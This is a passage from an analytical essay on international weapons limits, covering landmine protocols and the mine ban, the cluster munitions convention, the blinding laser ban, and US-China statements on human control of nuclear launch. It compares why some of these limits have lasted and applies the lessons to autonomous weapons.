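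The most precise limits are in the technical annex to the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, it sets two rates:

- No more than 10 percent of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

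Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines. Up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but at most ten may still work after 120 days. If the first mechanism only just meets its target, the backup has to disable 99 percent of the remaining mines.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same rates unless they are in a fenced, marked area under military guard, where they may stay live indefinitely. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, adds that the protocol bans anti-personnel mines with too little metal for standard detectors to find.

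The protocol has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' status record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. They include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which joined the later ban on anti-personnel mines. After 2010, the United States went further than the protocol required by giving up mines that had no time limit. But there is little public evidence on how often mines in the field meet the two rates, and Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine despite being a party.

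Many states thought the rules inadequate from the start. A mine that works for only 30 days can still be set off by either a soldier or a child during that time. Clearance teams cannot easily tell a dead mine from a live one, so they would have to treat all 1,000 leftover mines as dangerous. Fences and guards protect civilians only while the army stays, and it may later retreat. The annex also let states delay the self-destruction rules for up to nine years, and Belarus invoked that provision in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

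These objections also apply to preset limits on autonomous weapons, since a time limit does not make a weapon better at recognising its targets. The annex's rates for mines also govern the weapon's design, so an army can comply fully and still leave more live mines than those rates imply if mud or cold makes the mechanisms fail.

### The 1997 ban

In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one outside the CCW. The resulting treaty opened for signature in December 1997. It prohibits parties from using, stockpiling, producing or transferring anti-personnel mines. These mines "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", according to the treaty's preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*.

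The Mine Ban Treaty bans only anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. A soldier may still fire a mine by hand after seeing who is in front of it, and anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The treaty is therefore structured roughly like the ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons. It requires a human decision when the target is a person and leaves weapons aimed at vehicles to looser rules.

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. By late 2025, 31 parties had finished clearing their territory, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the research arm of the campaigns against both weapons. Clearance continues elsewhere. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from the British demining charity MAG.

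Mines and other leftover explosives still killed or injured 6,929 people that year, a five-year high, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Just over half of them were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), which never joined the treaty. This is some evidence that the ban works where it applies, but both countries have also had long civil wars, and the total includes explosives the treaty does not cover.

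The landmine ban suffered its worst setback in 2025, when five states moved to leave the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty still has 162 member states, including Lebanon, a new member.

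Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war remains bound until the war ends, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful. The United States, which never joined, sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024, breaking its own 32-year moratorium on exports, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. American officials defended the transfer partly by saying that the mines run on batteries and stop working within about two weeks, the same reasoning that underlies the 1996 rules.

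A full ban can therefore fail for the same reason as a compromise, when a neighbour that never accepted the limit attacks and the weapon starts to look necessary. But the five states had to withdraw openly and give six months' notice, and none claimed that its mines fell outside the ban. Governments that have promised only "appropriate" human judgment would never need to withdraw, because they could change what they consider appropriate.

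The 1996 compromise also proved useful in a way its critics did not expect, because all five states are still parties to the amended protocol and their new mines must meet its rules on self-destruction, fencing and detection. Without this weaker agreement, only the general law of armed conflict would have restricted those mines.

### Counting and weighing cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and then act like landmines. Nearly seven weeks of CCW negotiations in 2008 did not produce an agreement on cluster munitions. Norway had meanwhile started a separate process that led to a treaty, which MAG (2026) says was inspired by the mine ban.

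The Convention on Cluster Munitions, as the United Nations text has it, covers conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts a weapon that has all five of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism for destroying itself.
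- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, qualify. Each releases two submunitions that scan the ground below for a few seconds and fire at a vehicle if they find one, without anyone approving the particular vehicle. Autonomous targeting helps a weapon qualify under the treaty because a submunition that seeks out one tank does less harm than hundreds that explode wherever they land. An American bomb with similar sensors does not qualify because it carries 40 smaller warheads, which is over the treaty's limit however well the sensors work. A cap on attacks would restrict a swarm of drones in much the same way.

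During the negotiations, some governments wanted to exempt submunitions with a low failure rate instead. One candidate was the M85, which failed roughly 1 percent of the time in trials. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance teams found that about 5 to 10 percent had not exploded. Negotiators chose features that an inspector can check by opening the weapon, which is more reliable than depending on a manufacturer's reported failure rate.

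More than 100 states have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and there is no confirmed case of a party using cluster munitions since the treaty took effect in 2010. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine have not joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty.

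Most of the large military powers wanted a weaker agreement in the CCW. An early draft circulated by the United Nations (2010) used the same 20-kilogram definition but excluded any weapon described in a technical annex. By November 2011 the proposal was to ban cluster munitions made before 1980 and allow newer ones with a safeguard, such as self-destruction or a failure rate of at most 1 percent. States could delay some restrictions for 12 years.

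About 50 states refused, mostly because they thought the protocol would legitimize weapons that the 2008 treaty had just banned. The United States replied that the protocol would have required it to give up a large part of its stockpile. Both arguments were probably right. The consensus rule let governments that wanted strict rules block a lenient text here, but in 2026 it helped governments that wanted fewer obligations.

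The objectors may not have made a mistake, even though no cluster munitions rule bound the countries that went on to use these weapons in Ukraine. A related American promise suggests that the protocol might not have restrained them. In 2008 the Pentagon announced that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because it had failed to develop enough replacements and was worried about a war in Korea. The limit was clear, but keeping the promise would have left the army without a weapon it wanted.

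Similarly, CCW states failed to agree on a protocol for anti-vehicle mines. By 2006, "detectability" and "active life" were the most controversial issues in their talks, according to a coordinator's paper from UNODA. The states had regulated both properties for anti-personnel mines ten years earlier, and an inspector could have measured them just as easily in anti-vehicle mines.

### Blinding lasers

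In 1995, the year before they rewrote the mine rules, CCW states banned blinding laser weapons, which hardly any army had used. The protocol, included in GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind people who are not looking through an optical device such as binoculars. It defines blindness as an irreversible loss that leaves vision below 20/200 with both eyes, which means seeing less at 20 feet than a healthy eye sees at 200.

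Other lasers are still legal, and armies use them to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people. Some of these lasers can blind someone at close range. The protocol requires states to take feasible precautions against this, but it does not forbid blinding as a side effect of lawful use.

More than 100 states have joined the ban on blinding laser weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, and there is no well-documented case of an army using a dedicated blinding laser in battle since. The weapons were real. A Chinese company was advertising one in 1995, and the United States cancelled its own laser for use against sensors and eyes at about the time states adopted the ban. Disputes have been about lasers that the ban does not clearly cover. In 2018, for example, the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of shining lasers at American aircraft and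 slightly injuring two airmen's eyes, which China denied.

The ban on blinding lasers suggests that a limit can last without being easy to check. The ban depends on what the designers intended, and a manufacturer could describe a blinding laser as a powerful dazzler. It has probably lasted because armies gave up so little. A rifle can put a soldier out of action more cheaply, and no general wants their own troops to be blinded.

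The comparison therefore applies best to autonomous weapons that armies do not want, such as those in the class China called "unacceptable", which includes no known weapon. It applies much less to self-guiding drones, which Ukraine was using by the thousand in 2026.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. The one-sentence statement is not binding and does not define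 human control.

Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence act five weeks later. Under Section 1638 (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile), US policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person must do before a launch, so the principle requires human approval and not just supervision.

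The section still allows AI to assist with early warning and communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If the same software produced the warning, the confidence level and the summary, the president would be in much the same position as an officer who approves targets from a list.

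In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. Neither the 2024 statement nor section 1638 ensures that the next person in his position will also have grounds independent of the system for judging whether a warning is real.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a firmer rule. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill's limit on autonomous weapons is more flexible. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would forbid them to use lethal force only if they do so "without appropriate human judgment and supervision".

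During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Trump administration and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's list of the outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In its summary of the meeting, China stated that AI "must be kept under human control". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) thinks this phrase echoes the 2024 agreement, but points out that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. She sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other.

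Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In it, Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning military or nuclear use (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

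Bessent's version covers far more weapons than the 2024 sentence but restricts them less. A general who orders an offensive is "involved" in it, even if thousands of drones then choose their own targets. A single drone attacking a petrol station would hardly count as a "major military operation". The 2024 sentence at least requires a person to make one specific decision.

The nuclear principle has lasted mainly because no president or party chairman wants a machine, or a subordinate, to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for striking back if an attack had killed the leadership, reportedly kept a few officers in a bunker to make the final decision. Requiring a person to make such decisions also takes almost no staff or time because there are very few of them, whereas a drone war involves thousands of attacks a day.

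Outsiders cannot verify any of this, for the same reason that they cannot verify a drone's software settings. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons, but have not formally renounced one. It argues that they still have time to do so. Although AI changes quickly, militaries adopt it slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years rather than months.

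### What the lasting limits have in common

Common explanations for why some limits last are that outsiders can observe compliance, the rule covers a narrow class of weapons, and armies lose little by obeying it. The table also includes New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, because it is the best example of a limit that outsiders could check.

| Limit | Can outsiders check it? | Scope | Military cost | Record |
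|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 mine rules | Partly; metal and mechanisms, but not field failure rates | Narrow | Low to moderate | In force; major powers joined; field compliance unclear |
| 1997 mine ban | Mostly | All victim-activated anti-personnel mines | Low for most parties, high next to Russia | 162 parties; five left |
| 2008 cluster munitions treaty | Yes, by opening the weapon | Broad, with a narrow exemption | High for major powers | Parties comply; major users stayed out |
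| American 1 percent policy | Only through extensive testing | One country | High | Dropped before it took effect |
| Blinding laser ban | Poorly | Very narrow | Very low | No well-documented breach in battle |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No | One decision | Very low | No known breach; not binding |
| New START | Yes, by inspection and exchanges of data | Long-range nuclear forces | Rose over time | Expired in February 2026 |

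Whether a limit lasts does not seem to depend on how easy it is to check. New START capped the number of warheads and launchers, and inspectors counted them, but the treaty expired without a successor. Perry World House blames this on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. The two limits hardest to check, on blinding lasers and nuclear launch, have held so far.

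Observable criteria also make it difficult to weaken a rule quietly. A government cannot claim that a shell with 40 submunitions has fewer than ten, but it can easily claim that a rushed approval involved human judgment. Rules with observable criteria tend to end with a public withdrawal, which warns other states and gives them some time to respond.

Narrow scope matters less than it might seem. The mine ban went much further than the 1996 mine protocol and still attracted about 50 percent more states. Its simplicity probably helped, because campaigners could explain it in a sentence, without technical details such as how a mine's battery worked. Narrow rules did better with the major powers, which accepted the mine protocol and the laser ban but rejected both broader treaties.

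The record best fits the explanation that limits hold when armies lose little military advantage by keeping them. This reasoning can become circular, since any limit that armies keep can seem a minor loss afterwards, but in several cases the loss was visible in advance. The United States asked for an exception for Korea before it refused to sign the mine ban in 1997, and defended its need for cluster munitions before it stayed out of the 2008 treaty banning them. The states that left the mine ban had kept it for years, some of them while sharing a border with Russia, and changed their minds after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made a land war look more likely.

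These are only seven cases, and none involves a weapon whose behaviour an army can change overnight by updating its software. Still, they make it hard to argue that partial limits usually fail. Armies have obeyed several of these limits for decades, mostly where they gave up little by doing so. Most navies would give up very little under a rule that kept autonomous missile defences away from civilian aircraft. Armies would give up far more if their drones on a jammed front had to break off when they lost contact, so governments that want this rule should expect it to come under the same pressure that broke the mine ban along Russia's border.
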